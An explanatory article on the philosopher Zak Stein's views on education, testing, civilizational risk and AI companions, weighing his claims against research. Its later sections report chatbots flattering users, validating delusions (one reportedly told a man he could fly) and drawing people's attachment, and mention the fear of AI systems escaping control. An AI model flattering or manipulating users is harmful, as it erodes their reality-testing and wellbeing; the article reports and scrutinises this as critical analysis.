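# Zak Stein on AI, education and civilizational risk

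## Stein's work and the argument of "Education in a Time Between Worlds"

Zak (Zachary) Stein is an American philosopher of education who writes about how societies prepare the next generation to run them. He argues that a civilization lasts only as long as it can raise competent successors, and that social media designed to hold attention, AI systems that teach, and chatbots sold as friends or partners now interfere with this. He came to these subjects from the design of school tests.

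Stein studied philosophy and religion at Hampshire College, then educational neuroscience, human development and the philosophy of education at Harvard. While still a student, he co-founded what became Lectica, a nonprofit that develops alternatives to the usual standardized tests, according to the biography accompanying The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on Education, Tech & Religion* (2020). His dissertation became his first book, *Social Justice and Educational Measurement*, on the history and ethics of testing. *Education in a Time Between Worlds* followed in March 2019. He also co-founded the Consilience Project and the Civilization Research Institute, which study large-scale risks to society.

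### Lectica and the trouble with tests

Stein argues that school tests don't measure anything. He and Theo Dawson, the developmental psychologist who runs Lectica and was his mentor for a long time, explain this in *Learning in a Way that Actually Matters* (2026), an episode of Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification. A ruler stays the same whether it is held against a plank, a foot or a cat. Biting an apple to find out if it's sweet is also informative, but it is a test rather than a measurement, and a scientist studying the apple would use a different method. Stein thinks IQ scores are more like the bite than like a ruler's measurements.

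Lectica tries to measure hierarchical complexity. In the psychologist Michael Commons's model, a piece of reasoning is one level higher when it organizes two or more pieces from the level below in a non-arbitrary way. For example, a pupil who states a rule for weighing what each side in a quarrel wants is reasoning at a higher level than one who only reports what each side wants, because the rule has the two wishes as its parts. The subject of the quarrel doesn't affect the score, which is why Dawson calls the measure free of content.

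Stein wrote his dissertation on No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that rewarded and punished schools according to test results. The law gave schools a strong incentive to game the tests, and in Atlanta staff cheated across the district, from the superintendent down. Stein takes his test of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, asking whether you would accept a testing system if you didn't know whether you'd be rich, poor, gifted or learning-disabled. He says the SAT, the American college entrance exam, fails this test because scores rise with family income and money buys preparation. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on Educational Systems Collapse*, Rutt, a former technology executive, objected that people differ in their appetite for risk. Stein replied that behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance" nobody knows their own appetite for risk either. His reply follows Rawls's rules correctly,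 but the economist John Harsanyi started from similar ignorance and concluded that one should maximize the average outcome, which is more favorable to selective exams.

Dawson's main evidence that schools do harm comes from a literacy project that Lectica ran with Harvard in the 2010s. Several times over a few years, thousands of public-school pupils along the US east coast answered questions with no single correct answer. Scorers rated the answers for complexity and for clarity, meaning roughly whether the sentences connect and make a point. Pupils whose first answers were clear developed faster. Most pupils' answers weren't clear, and the researchers projected that the majority of the sample would probably stop developing in ninth grade. Stein adds that many of these children would have done fairly well on a multiple-choice or vocabulary test.

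Dawson blames years of memorizing. The study can't show that, at least as she describes it, because it compares clear writers with unclear ones, not tested schools with untested ones. When Hagens asked for the second comparison, Dawson said there isn't one because schools that reject testing won't let anyone assess their pupils. Poverty or weak early reading could produce both the muddled answers and the slow growth.

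Lectica's newer tool is a journal in which pupils respond to a prompt once a week for fifteen or twenty minutes, for example by explaining how multiplication works. They then discuss each other's answers in small groups. Pupils see a growth curve without a score, while the teacher sees where each pupil stands. Dawson told The Great Simplification that the old clarity ratings correlate at almost 0.5 with a statistic from the new scoring system, and that teachers will therefore be able to spot a child who has stopped learning and started memorizing. A correlation of 0.5 means that one measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, which is respectable for research but rather weak for diagnosing a particular child.

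It's also unclear whether anything so general exists to be measured. In a conversation presented by the Hoover Institution, the education expert Daisy Christodoulou argues that skills are "stubbornly domain-specific", so chess masters and surgeons can't transfer their expertise to other fields. Her objection makes a single score for a pupil's whole mind harder to defend, but it doesn't rule out a content-free measure, which can give the same pupil different scores in history and algebra.

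Stein is less careful with history than with theory, at least in conversation. He attributes the use of the SAT to sort high-school students to the Sputnik scare, but the SAT dates from 1926 and the Educational Testing Service from 1947, ten years before Sputnik. Sputnik did bring federal money for testing. Stein took from the Lectica years mainly a question about design, which is whether a given tool makes teachers more expert, more like surgeons or lawyers who judge under uncertainty, or de-skills them on the way to replacing them.

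### Education beyond the school

The phrase "time between worlds" comes from Immanuel Wallerstein, the American sociologist who founded world-systems theory and treated capitalism as one connected economy that began to form in the sixteenth century. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on Education in a Time Between Worlds*, the first of three long interviews about the book in June 2020, Stein explained that he uses the phrase for the recurring periods when the leading power in the system has decayed and no clear order has replaced it. In *Education In A Time Between Worlds*, a chapter he released ahead of the book, Stein (2018) goes further and argues that the years from 2000 to 2050 are a turning point at which capitalism itself hits its limits, having nearly exhausted the biosphere, and a different kind of system has to take over.

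A change of leading power is different from a change of the whole system. Capitalism continued when the British displaced the Dutch and when the Americans displaced the British. On this account, the whole system has changed only once, when capitalism displaced feudalism, and one case isn't much to forecast from. Stein's argument depends on a change of the whole system, since only a new kind of society would call for a new kind of education. His model is John Amos Comenius, the seventeenth-century Czech educator who saw that the printing press made mass textbooks possible and built a plan for public schooling on them. Stein regards digital technology as a change as large as the printing press.

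Stein uses "education" to mean everything through which one generation forms the next, of which schools are a recent part. Children learn what food is from supermarkets, without anyone explaining it, and they learn from advertising what is normal, what counts as illness and who they ought to be. Stein credits the idea to the philosopher John Dewey. It matters to his argument because, if schools are one influence among many, reforming them alone won't do much, and blaming teachers and mothers is misplaced.

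Stein mainly blames the failure of schools on what he calls reductive human capital theory, the view that schools exist to supply the economy with skills. He says that policy based on this view depletes things it doesn't measure, such as motivation, conscience and trust. A student who borrows the price of a house to attend college sits in the lecture as a customer who expects to be right, even though students need to find out where they're wrong. Pupils also spend years on exercises that help nobody, when they could be doing useful work alongside adults. They eventually notice this and stop taking even the good teachers seriously. They no longer recognize what Stein calls teacherly authority, the legitimate standing of a person from whom others are willing to learn.

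Stein extends the complaint to medication. He told The Jim Rutt Show that when a bored or unhappy boy fails at school, adults diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and treat the boy's brain when they should first look at the school. This is a fair warning about hasty diagnosis. But Stein says he's leaving the science of ADHD aside, and then calls it "completely erroneous" to think that some children need the drugs as diabetics need insulin. He can't settle that question without the twin studies and drug trials he has set aside.

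Stein wants to replace schools with public "educational hubs" that combine a library, museum, workshop and daycare. Staff and local people would run apprenticeships, short-lived classes and mixed-age interest groups there, without grade averages, class ranks or year groups. Parents would get stipends or a basic income so that they had time to take part. In the 2018 chapter Stein insists that nobody should dismantle the schools or sell them off, but two years later he told Rutt he was "in favor of dismantling the schools". He most likely means to keep the buildings and the public money and drop nearly everything else.

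The pandemic began a year after the book came out. Stein said he had urged some school districts to set up a hub network as a backup, and that none did. Based on what teachers told him, he judged the rush to remote lessons mostly an abject failure. That is evidence against putting children in front of laptops at home, which he already opposed, but it doesn't show whether the hubs would have worked.

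### What digital technology could do, and what it does

The hubs depend on computers, although Stein jokes that he may be a Luddite. Software could match a teenager with a researcher or a master carpenter across town, assemble a class for an afternoon, search enormous libraries for class material, and link five people in one room with five in another. He says none of this was feasible before digital networks. He worries that people confuse an environment full of information with an educational one.

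His best example is a child who looks up the American Revolution on YouTube. Stein points out in The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on Education, Tech & Religion* that good material is already there and could form a sensible course, starting with an overview, then covering one event in detail, then the people involved, then something harder. Instead, recommendation software picks the next video based on what the child has already watched, and the company tunes it to hold attention and sell advertisements. A curriculum is mostly a decision about what order to teach things in, and here nobody who cares whether the child understands the Revolution has made that decision. In Stein's version, a teacher chooses one or two videos, plays them, and discusses them with the pupils.

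Rutt, who built some of the earliest consumer online services, started designing the product on air. Teachers would set a sequence for each pupil, with a class forum and a short quiz after, say, a video on the Federalist Papers. He put the cost at perhaps $20 million, or a hundred person-years of work. Stein replied that such products were already a growth market and that many of them track every mouse click a pupil makes. He thought building the software was easy compared with finding skilled teachers and a setting in which pupils would accept them as teachers.

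In Stein's account, educational technology is good when an educator sets the order of the material, the owner doesn't profit from keeping the child online, the system isn't also used for surveillance, and using it leads people back to spending time with each other. Stein cites television as a precedent for getting this wrong. Its promoters promised that it would educate a democracy, much as the internet's promoters did in the 1990s, but advertising came to fund both.

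Rutt pushed back on this too. He had read every interesting science book in his local libraries by the age of eleven, and thought Google Scholar and Khan Academy's free video lessons would have helped him enormously. Stein agreed that Khan Academy is an incredible resource, but he judges a system by what it does for the worst-off, in this case children who can't direct their own learning. He compared Facebook to a park where you can play basketball if you first walk past the crack dealers.

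It's a good answer about Facebook but a weaker one about Khan Academy, which has no dealers. There Stein falls back on the science of learning, which he summarizes as favouring lasting relationships, emotion, movement and hands-on work. Even if all of that is right, a child may still learn fractions well from half an hour alone with a good program, and then build something with other people. The research is evidence against seven hours a day at a screen, but it doesn't establish how much is too much.

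### Thirteen social miracles

Stein accepts that his kind of school couldn't survive in the present economy. Parents would ask how the graduates were going to find jobs. So he lists the changes that would make it possible, thirteen "social miracles", and calls the exercise concrete utopian theorizing, a term he takes from the philosopher Roy Bhaskar. The economic ones are:

- a cancellation of debts for students and nations
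- a guaranteed basic income
- a decentralized safety net
- democratic governments, workplaces and schools
- public regulation of finance

The rest cover legal protection of the biosphere for its own sake, renewable energy, a new division of land and farming, worldwide demilitarization, mutual respect among religions, an end to alienation and to oppression based on race or sex, and science in the service of people.

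The basic income shows how the miracles depend on one another. As long as people must sell their labour to live, job preparation will crowd out everything else a school might do. A guaranteed income would ease that pressure, but without financial reform, lenders could take the money. If people spend it on more goods, energy use will rise, so the energy has to be renewable. Stein told The Jim Rutt Show that several of the miracles would be bad ideas on their own and that he has no plan for achieving any of them. He called the list a thought experiment about how far the imagination has to stretch if education is the goal.

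Published reviews of the book seem to be scarce, and most of the response has come from sympathetic podcast hosts. Musing Mind called it "one of the most comprehensive, rigorous, potent visions" of where culture might go, and praised Stein for getting down to policy. Rutt, also an admirer, challenged him the most. He disliked a line about creating "a new kind of human", since regimes from the Jacobins to the Khmer Rouge have killed people in pursuit of that goal. Stein said he now prefers "person", and means the sort of change electricity brought, achieved through education rather than force or biology. Rutt also asked who would choose what the hubs teach, given that West Texas might vote that climate change is a hoax. Stein answered that everybody has to decide, locally but through a common process that guarantees some quality, and admitted he didn't know exactly what that would look like.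 He also conceded that a failed school system leaves people poorly equipped to repair it.

Calling the list a thought experiment protects it from the charge of being impractical, but also makes it hard to test. If every reform needs all the others, the failure of one can't count as evidence against the scheme, because a defender can always blame the absence of the other twelve. Stein did make one forecast in June 2020, that debt cancellation and a basic income looked likely to come sooner rather than later. Three years later, the US Supreme Court struck down the federal government's broad plan to cancel student debt, and the pandemic payments to households had long since stopped. The hub is much easier to test than the miracles, because a single district could open one and follow the children.

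### AI, then and later

AI is a minor part of the 2019 argument. When Stein discussed the book, it came up as automation that might shrink the market for wage labour and as the technology behind Facebook's feed. Stein compares the computer in the hub to the blackboard and the textbook. He treats it as an aid to put aside once a conversation has started, not as a teacher.

Stein came closest to the present debate when he responded to an idea of Rutt's on The Jim Rutt Show. Rutt asked why, if learning depends on two people attending to the same thing, we shouldn't build robots that gesture, follow a child's gaze and raise their eyebrows. He had in mind Kismet, an expressive robot head from MIT, and wanted to suggest the idea to friends with a robotics company. "Please don't," said Stein. He argued that a machine has no attention to share, so the child is alone with it, and that people who lose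 their jobs to automation could do the teaching. Rutt answered that children soon forget that such a robot isn't alive, that there may not be enough good adults, and that by 2030 the best robot might serve many children better than the teacher they would otherwise get. Stein granted that it would probably happen.

The technology arrived sooner than expected, and without a robot's face. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the time of The Great Simplification's *Hacking Human Attachment* (2025) Stein was discussing chatbots as a cause of mental atrophy and a threat to people's capacity for intimacy. The book's argument only partly applies to them, because its main target is a feed that chooses the next video in order to sell advertisements. A chatbot can explain the Revolution in a sensible order, take questions, notice a mistake and go back over it, and its maker may charge a subscription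 fee and show no advertisements. It could pass most of the tests that YouTube fails, but Stein's objection to the robot, that there is nobody there, still applies.

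## Why Stein treats education as a civilizational risk

Stein began to worry about the collapse of civilizations because of the No Child Left Behind Act. He became convinced that a government could break an education system with one sweeping policy, and that the country would then stop producing people able to run it. He said on The Great Simplification in May 2024 that he hadn't known at the time that a field studied such collapses.

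Stein argues that technology and the economy change faster than the institutions that prepare the young. This educational lag leaves children prepared for a world that no longer exists. When they later have to run the power grid, the courts and the hospitals, he says, they can't repair what they have inherited, and institutions begin to fail.

Stein thinks young people may also refuse to keep the civilization going. He sees the adolescent mental health crisis as a loss of the will to do so, among teenagers who have watched adults fail to agree on anything, or even to stop companies from preying on the young. A capable generation that withdrew its support could do as much damage as an incompetent one.

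When Hagens, the host, concluded that schools change too slowly, Stein answered, "Yes and no." He wants schools to be somewhat conservative because they pass on what older generations know, and he thinks No Child Left Behind did harm partly because it changed so much so fast. He explains what followed using the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse because adding complexity brings them shrinking returns. Officials saw poor results and added tests, which made the teaching worse. Because officials also judged schools by test scores, they responded with more testing. Stein calls this an iatrogenic spiral, after the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

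### Rome, the printing press and No Child Left Behind

Hagens asked whether any past civilization had collapsed for lack of education. Stein named Rome, but called this an inference. He suggested that its bureaucracy became so bloated, corrupt and fragile that older people could no longer pass on all the unwritten knowledge needed to maintain it.

Roman history doesn't fit Stein's argument very well. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476, but the schools outlasted the state. A generation later Boethius and Cassiodorus, both highly educated in the old Roman manner, held high office under the Gothic king who ruled Italy. The eastern half of the empire, with a similar bureaucracy and similar schools, lasted until 1453. What the West had lost by 476 was mostly land and the taxes that paid for its army. Stein could answer that schools of rhetoric don't teach anyone to hold a frontier,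 and that unwritten knowledge leaves no record when it disappears. That may be right, but without such a record Rome isn't evidence for his argument either.

His other large case is the end of feudalism. Printing and new accounting methods developed faster than the old schools could adapt, and Europe eventually replaced those schools with public education in reading, mathematics and science. This is a better example of education lagging behind, but a poor one of collapse. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1450, and most European states made schooling compulsory only in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. In between, Europeans fought terrible religious wars, but they also grew richer and conquered much of the world.

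Stein says that the economy and technology "always" outpace schools. If so, lag alone can't explain why some societies fall, and the danger must depend on how large the lag gets. He thinks it is growing, and dates the first real sense of a generation gap to the 1960s. But he gives no measure of the lag and doesn't say how large it must be to become dangerous, so almost any outcome is compatible with his thesis.

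No Child Left Behind allows a fairer test, because some states had similar rules before 2002 and others didn't. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared the two groups on a national exam that carried no rewards or penalties, so teachers had little reason to drill for it. They found that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores but had no measurable effect on reading. These results don't suggest a broken system, although Stein would say that scores miss the motivation and trust he cares about. The pupils are now in their twenties and thirties, so researchers could make the same comparison for how well they do skilled work, or whether they vote and serve on local boards. Stein's thesis would be much better if it could be tested in this way.

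Stein does propose one experiment. He would choose a city, dismantle its schools with the residents' consent, give everyone a basic income and build his network of educational hubs. If the city weren't happier, more productive and smarter in three years, he said, "then we learn." This would test only his remedy, and even that result would be hard to interpret because the basic income could also affect it.

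### The metacrisis

Stein first heard the word "metacrisis" in 2015 at the Integral Theory Conference, where he also met Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who works on catastrophic risk. The idea is that ecological, technological, political and psychological crises share underlying causes, so nobody can solve them one at a time.

Schmachtenberger thinks today's major problems mostly come from how people solved earlier ones. Economic growth made people richer and damaged the environment, and the pursuit of national security produced nuclear weapons. On The Jim Rutt Show, he gave examples of how attempts to address climate change can also go wrong. If a country uses nitrogen fertilizer to grow plants that absorb carbon dioxide, the climate benefits for a while, but the fertilizer enlarges the dead zones in the ocean. If some countries join a carbon credit scheme and others stay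 out, the ones outside may gain power over the ones inside, and people who foresee this will lobby against the scheme.

Hagens introduces Stein as someone who puts education at the root of civilizational risk. Stein himself is more modest in the interview, where he asks for an "educational renaissance" as much as for economic, technological and political reform. But the other reforms depend on education, because people have to be able to carry them out and their children have to want to continue them.

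Stein considers value a deeper issue than education. Schools have to decide what children should become, and he says a culture that treats values as arbitrary can't guide that decision. He argues that values such as integrity and intimacy are as real as physical fields, and that no earlier civilization was based on the idea that it was meaningless. Hagens replied that he finds it empowering to be stardust that happened to become conscious. Stein's own example of a judgment that isn't relative is that a way of life which lets others live theirs is better than one that squashes them. He calls this view in the spirit of Rawls or the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Like Hagens's sense of empowerment, the judgment doesn't depend on a meaningful universe. Rawls designed his later theory so that people who disagree about metaphysics could all accept it.

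The proposed root of the metacrisis is education in Hagens's summary, a mistaken idea of value for Stein, and the incentives of the underlying systems for Schmachtenberger. These call for different remedies. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* describes the metacrisis as "a unified theory for making sense of the world", and a theory that broad ought to rule something out. It appears to rule out solving large problems separately, which people have done. Health workers eradicated smallpox without reforming capitalism or changing anyone's metaphysics. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering.

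The ozone treaty also supplies the best reply. Manufacturers turned to substitutes that spared the ozone layer, but many of them were powerful greenhouse gases, the kind of displaced harm Schmachtenberger describes. In 2016, governments agreed to amend the same narrow treaty to cut those gases as well. The sensible lesson is to check where a solution shifts harm, which is good advice but far short of a unified theory. Stein's point about education holds up better if education is a condition of success rather than the cause of every crisis, since people not yet born will have to enforce the treaty.

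### The work with Schmachtenberger

Schmachtenberger and Stein co-founded the Civilization Research Institute, a nonprofit, and the Consilience Project, its online publication. *About This Site*, on Schmachtenberger's website Civilization Emerging, gives the institute's aim as a mature global civilization that avoids "the twin failure modes of catastrophes and dystopias". The project runs on donations and has no advertising or paywall. Its essays cover subjects such as bad-faith argument, the idea of progress and how to mislead people with true facts. It no longer publishes on a regular schedule. The institute's researchers also write white papers that they circulate privately, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*.

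The essays are unsigned. The project's editors say this makes readers judge the content instead of the author, and protects writers from reprisals. The institute takes responsibility for the views but warns that they aren't necessarily those of each team member. It is therefore risky to quote an essay as Stein's opinion, even though his role on the staff list is editorial and strategy. The essay on progress, for example, reflects Schmachtenberger's current thinking, according to the host of the podcast Denizen.

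Schmachtenberger credits Stein with "civilizational autopoiesis", the idea that a civilization continually remakes itself by developing in each generation the capacities it needs. Schmachtenberger adds that citizens of an open society have to understand the issues their government decides, so an open society needs more education, and better journalism, than a closed one.

Stein's part in the essay on technology is also fairly clear. He defended it at length on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 067*), speaking as one of the people behind it, and said that one of its main examples came from his own earlier research. Rutt challenged him on the essay, but was a friendly questioner because he is an adviser to the project.

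### Nihilistic design and the bathroom scale

The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral* argues that tools change what their users care about. It uses "nihilistic design" to mean building technology as if it were neutral about values, without asking how it changes its users. On that neutral view, a hammer can build a house or kill a man, depending on who holds it. Stein's example of a tool that changes what its users care about is the bathroom scale.

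The bathroom scale begins as a convenience that lets people check their weight at home instead of only at the doctor's, and some start to check it every morning. The number is exact, private and always available, and it begins to stand for health in general, although blood pressure and fitness are better guides. People come to value losing weight for its own sake. Industries grow up around that wish, selling diet plans, pills and fashions, and give people more reasons to weigh themselves. The scale's inventor intended none of this. Stein sees the same pattern in the SAT, which also reduces a person to a number that institutions then treat as important.

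The first steps are plausible. The writers go further and report a clear correlation between the availability of scales and anorexia. Stein repeated this to Rutt, but added that some societies have scales with less anorexia, and that the link isn't causal. He was right to add this. Doctors described anorexia in the 1870s, decades before scales were common in homes, and a country that can afford bathroom scales also has fashion magazines and more doctors to diagnose anorexia. The scale makes it easier to obsess over weight, but that is a weaker claim than the correlation suggests.

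Other technologies go further because people can't easily refuse them. Smartphones were optional at first, but doing without one became a serious handicap once employers, friends and banks assumed that everyone had one. Stein's theory of education applies to such devices. He learned from Lewis Mumford, the American historian of cities and technology, to see a city as something that educates its residents. By the same reasoning, a device that everyone must use is a kind of compulsory schooling whose content nobody has reviewed.

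The writers' alternative is "axiological design", from the philosophical term for the study of value. Designers would consider a product's effects on minds and relationships from the start, along with the other technologies around it. The writers acknowledge forerunners, and Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD* dates one such method to the 1990s. According to Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, philosophers widely reject the idea that technology is value-neutral, and the open question is whether talk of values in technology is a figure of speech or a factual claim. The scale example contains a factual claim, since researchers could check whether people who get a scale begin to care more about their weight.

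Rutt raised two practical objections. He doubted that a 23-year-old at Harvard could have foreseen that measuring how long people stay on Facebook would help to spread the QAnon conspiracy theory. He also recalled working around 1980 at The Source, an early online service that could barely afford to stay in business, let alone study its remote effects on society. Stein agreed that nobody can predict most such effects. But he said some are obvious, as when a company deliberately makes a product addictive. For the others, he wants people to monitor products after release, much as inspectors monitor factory pollution. That is a good answer to the first objection. For the second, he suggested that companies pool staff and money, but firms that compete for the same users have little reason to do so, and Stein admitted that he didn't know how to bring it about.

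Rutt also pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg sincerely believed in connecting people, which doesn't sound nihilistic. Stein replied that nihilistic design means falling back on whichever value takes no thought to defend, usually money or growth, rather than having no values at all. He said that he and his colleagues chose an inflammatory term on purpose. "Unreflective design" would be more accurate and less likely to annoy engineers.

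### Extinction, loss of control and a new kind of human

AI worries Stein more than any other technology. When Hagens asked what he would do with a magic wand, Stein said he would pause all work on AI at once.

Part of Stein's reason is the usual fear that engineers might lose control of a system that acts on its own and departs from the values they gave it. He doubts that anyone can prevent this because, he says, working out what a good life is for a particular person is a "non-computable" problem, which human brains somehow solve and machines never will. This argument is weak. In mathematics, a problem is non-computable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case, and there's no good evidence that brains can solve such problems either. Giving good advice doesn't require being right every time, even for a wise grandmother. Even if Stein were correct, his argument would show that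 machines make poor mentors, not that engineers can't control them.

His more original worry is what he calls "the death of our humanity", in which people go on living but lose what made them human, such as the ability to perceive what is valuable. He distinguishes this from the death of humanity, in which everybody dies. He thinks the fear of extinction could lead to the death of our humanity if governments tried to make everyone safe by conditioning the whole population into harmless, predictable behaviour. He compares the result to a world-sized version of the Skinner box, a cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards.

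Stein thinks the most likely route is through childhood. AI assistants would become tutors and take over more of what parents do, until a generation was raised more by machines than by people. He suspects that this generation and its elders might no longer recognize each other as the same kind of moral being, which he calls "speciation". The split would be moral, since the two groups could still have children together. Two years later, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Hacks Your Brain’s Attachment System (with Zak Stein)* (2026) gave a chapter to education, collapse and speciation.

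This danger could arise even if the AI tutors worked exactly as their makers intended and nobody wanted a new species. Stein imagines transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, welcoming the change as the plan all along, though most parents would only have wanted help with homework. He expects the early results to look good, with children learning more and burning themselves on the stove less often. That makes his scenario harder to notice than a catastrophe, and also harder to test, because early success would count as a warning sign. He gives no figure for how much machine upbringing is too much.

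Stein models the idea on Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature*, a book about genetic engineering. Habermas feared that people whose parents had designed their genes would see their own actions as someone else's decisions and no longer feel like their parents' equals. But he distinguished sharply between genes and upbringing, because a teenager can argue with an upbringing and reject parts of it but can't do the same with a genome. By that reasoning, children raised by machines could still rebel. Stein's best answer would be that children learn how to argue with their upbringing from other people, and that an AI tutor that can always predict what they want to hear may never give them the practice.

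## Attention technology, AI companions and psychological harm

Stein sees social media as the first mass experiment with AI. Feeds designed to hold children's attention leave them with less for parents, teachers and friends. Because he thinks learning depends on shared attention, he expects this loss to affect how children develop. He described what he fears will come next in *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026), an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative technology. The Center's written summary, *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, blames social media for a loneliness epidemic, political polarization and fractured attention spans.

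The better experiments support a milder version of this. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and compared them with users who stayed. Those who left saw more of their friends and family, held slightly less polarized views and were a little happier, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Luca Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by a similar amount. These results suggest a real but small harm. Neither team studied children, and neither could determine the effects of growing up with social media feeds.

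### From attention to attachment

Stein distinguishes attention, which concerns where people look, from attachment, which concerns who they become. Attachment is the psychological system that bonds children to caregivers and shapes later close relationships. Stein calls design that draws this system toward a machine "attachment hacking". He thinks AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants) draw attachment in much the same way that social media drew attention.

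Stein's account begins in infancy. Babies stay close to whoever feeds and comforts them because they can't survive alone. They learn from this whether other people are reliable, and the early bond becomes a template for later ones. The idea comes from the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, and most developmental psychologists accept some form of it. Stein goes further, calling the quality of a person's major attachments "the main predictor of your mental health". Reviews led by the psychologists Pasco Fearon and Ashleigh Groh found smaller effects than this implies. Insecurely attached children scored about 0.3 standard deviations worse on aggression and similar problems, and about 0.15 worse on anxiety and low mood. Stein also counts relationships formed later in life, which these figures leave out. Still, they suggest that a poor early bond with a parent doesn't determine a child's future,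 so a bad relationship with a chatbot may not determine it either.

An AI companion is available at any hour, never gets tired of the user and praises them freely. Stein expects people to put less effort into friends and family as a result, and those relationships to decline. Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, calls them "hyper attachment objects" for similar reasons, according to Harvard, though he thinks reliable support can also help people. Constant availability may matter less than Stein supposes. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found inconsistent evidence across studies linking availability to problematic use, and more consistent evidence linking such use to seeing the AI as warm, emotionally intelligent or sentient.

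Children have always loved objects that can't love them back, but Stein thinks AI companions are more worrying than teddy bears. A teddy bear, he says, never tries to convince a child that it's real. It is what psychologists call a transitional object, which helps the child cope while a parent is away and eventually cope without the bear. Stein says a healthy child will always choose their mother over the bear. An AI companion talks back, simulates feelings and adapts to the user, and Stein thinks it soothes users instead of teaching them to soothe themselves.

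A therapist who commented on the Center's summary thought that this missed the main difference. A child with a teddy bear still lives among people who care for them, whereas a companion often replaces those people. On this view, a talking toy in a loving home is less dangerous than a plain chatbot in an empty one. Researchers could check this now that manufacturers sell AI toys. Fairplay (2026) mentions that the children's advocacy group has already warned parents about these toys, but it does not compare them with ordinary ones.

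### Reading a mind that may not be there

People constantly guess at each other's minds. A child wonders whether mom is really pleased or just saying so, and finds out by watching her. Stein calls this mirror neuron activity. With a chatbot, he says, the guessing goes on for hours but there is nothing to find out, and he suggests this can wear down a person's ability to test reality. He hypothesizes that it could produce states like psychosis in people who have never had them.

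Stein's neuroscience is out of date. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another animal do so. After Italian researchers described them in the 1990s, some scientists credited them with empathy, language and much else. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that these brain areas help with fairly basic tasks, such as telling one kind of grip from another, but not directly with inferring what people intend. Inferring intentions depends largely on other regions. A typed conversation also has no movements to mirror. Stein could drop the mirror neurons and still claim that people keep attributing feelings to a chatbot even when they know better.

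He also says that users can't be right or wrong about a chatbot's internal state because "there is no internal state of an LLM" (large language model, the system behind a chatbot). If he means that an LLM has no feelings, he may well be correct, but then a user who thinks the chatbot is proud of her is wrong. If he means that it has no internal representations, he is mistaken. Yida Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could read a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, sex, education and wealth from the activity inside the model, and that changing the estimate changed the chatbot's answers. This doesn't show that the chatbot feels anything, but it does mean that users can be right or wrong about its internal state.

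Stein argues more convincingly that the conversation itself won't correct the mistake. A friend who only pretends to care will forget a birthday or fail to turn up, while a chatbot can produce affectionate text indefinitely. Flattery is probably a more direct threat to reality-testing. Someone with an odd theory about physics usually has friends who look doubtful, but a chatbot may call the theory brilliant. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis warns that anyone who enters unusual or depressive ideas into a chatbot risks making them worse.

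Companies can adjust how much a chatbot flatters, though the Center claims in its summary that a companion "will never push back". OpenAI reportedly made ChatGPT less warm and less flattering when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users hated the change.

### AI psychosis and the cases behind it

"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or breakdowns linked to long chatbot use. The Center's examples include a young man who planned to jump from a nineteen-story building because ChatGPT had told him he could fly. Stein dislikes the label because it makes the problem sound rare. He worries more about what he calls subclinical attachment disorder, a preference for intimacy with machines over intimacy with friends, partners or parents. That isn't an established diagnosis either, and people who had it might feel fine.

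According to the Center for Humane Technology, Stein has analyzed dozens of cases by reading transcripts and interviewing those affected. He doesn't seem to have published them, so other researchers can't check how he chose the cases or what else was going on in these people's lives. SPIRALS, a Stanford project that collects chat transcripts from people who report harm, has released a paper on delusional conversations, so such material can be published.

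Published cases can show that a breakdown happened, what the chatbot wrote and which came first, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 100 million chatbot users would have about 27,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect.

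Psychiatrists have described a woman who came to believe that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. She recovered after about a week in hospital. The chatbot had told her she wasn't crazy, which probably made things worse. But she was also taking a prescribed stimulant, and stimulants can cause psychosis by themselves, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

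The psychiatrist John Torous thinks the debate has mostly ignored predisposition. He told Harvard Medicine that some people clearly shouldn't use chatbots, just as patients at high risk of schizophrenia shouldn't use cannabis. That differs from Stein's view that everyone is vulnerable, and it calls for different measures, namely screening and warnings for a minority.

The most useful figures on frequency come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Both Stein and his critics can cite these figures, because the number of people is large but the share of users is tiny. The estimates don't include how many of these people were ill before they started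 using ChatGPT.

### Do companions make people lonelier?

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, reports a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. According to Stanford (2026), 244 of them also shared their chats. People with fewer friends were somewhat more likely to seek companionship from the chatbots, and those who sought it reported lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48). SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), which gives these figures, adds that the link was stronger among heavy users and those who confided most. Light use for entertainment, curiosity or work showed no such link.

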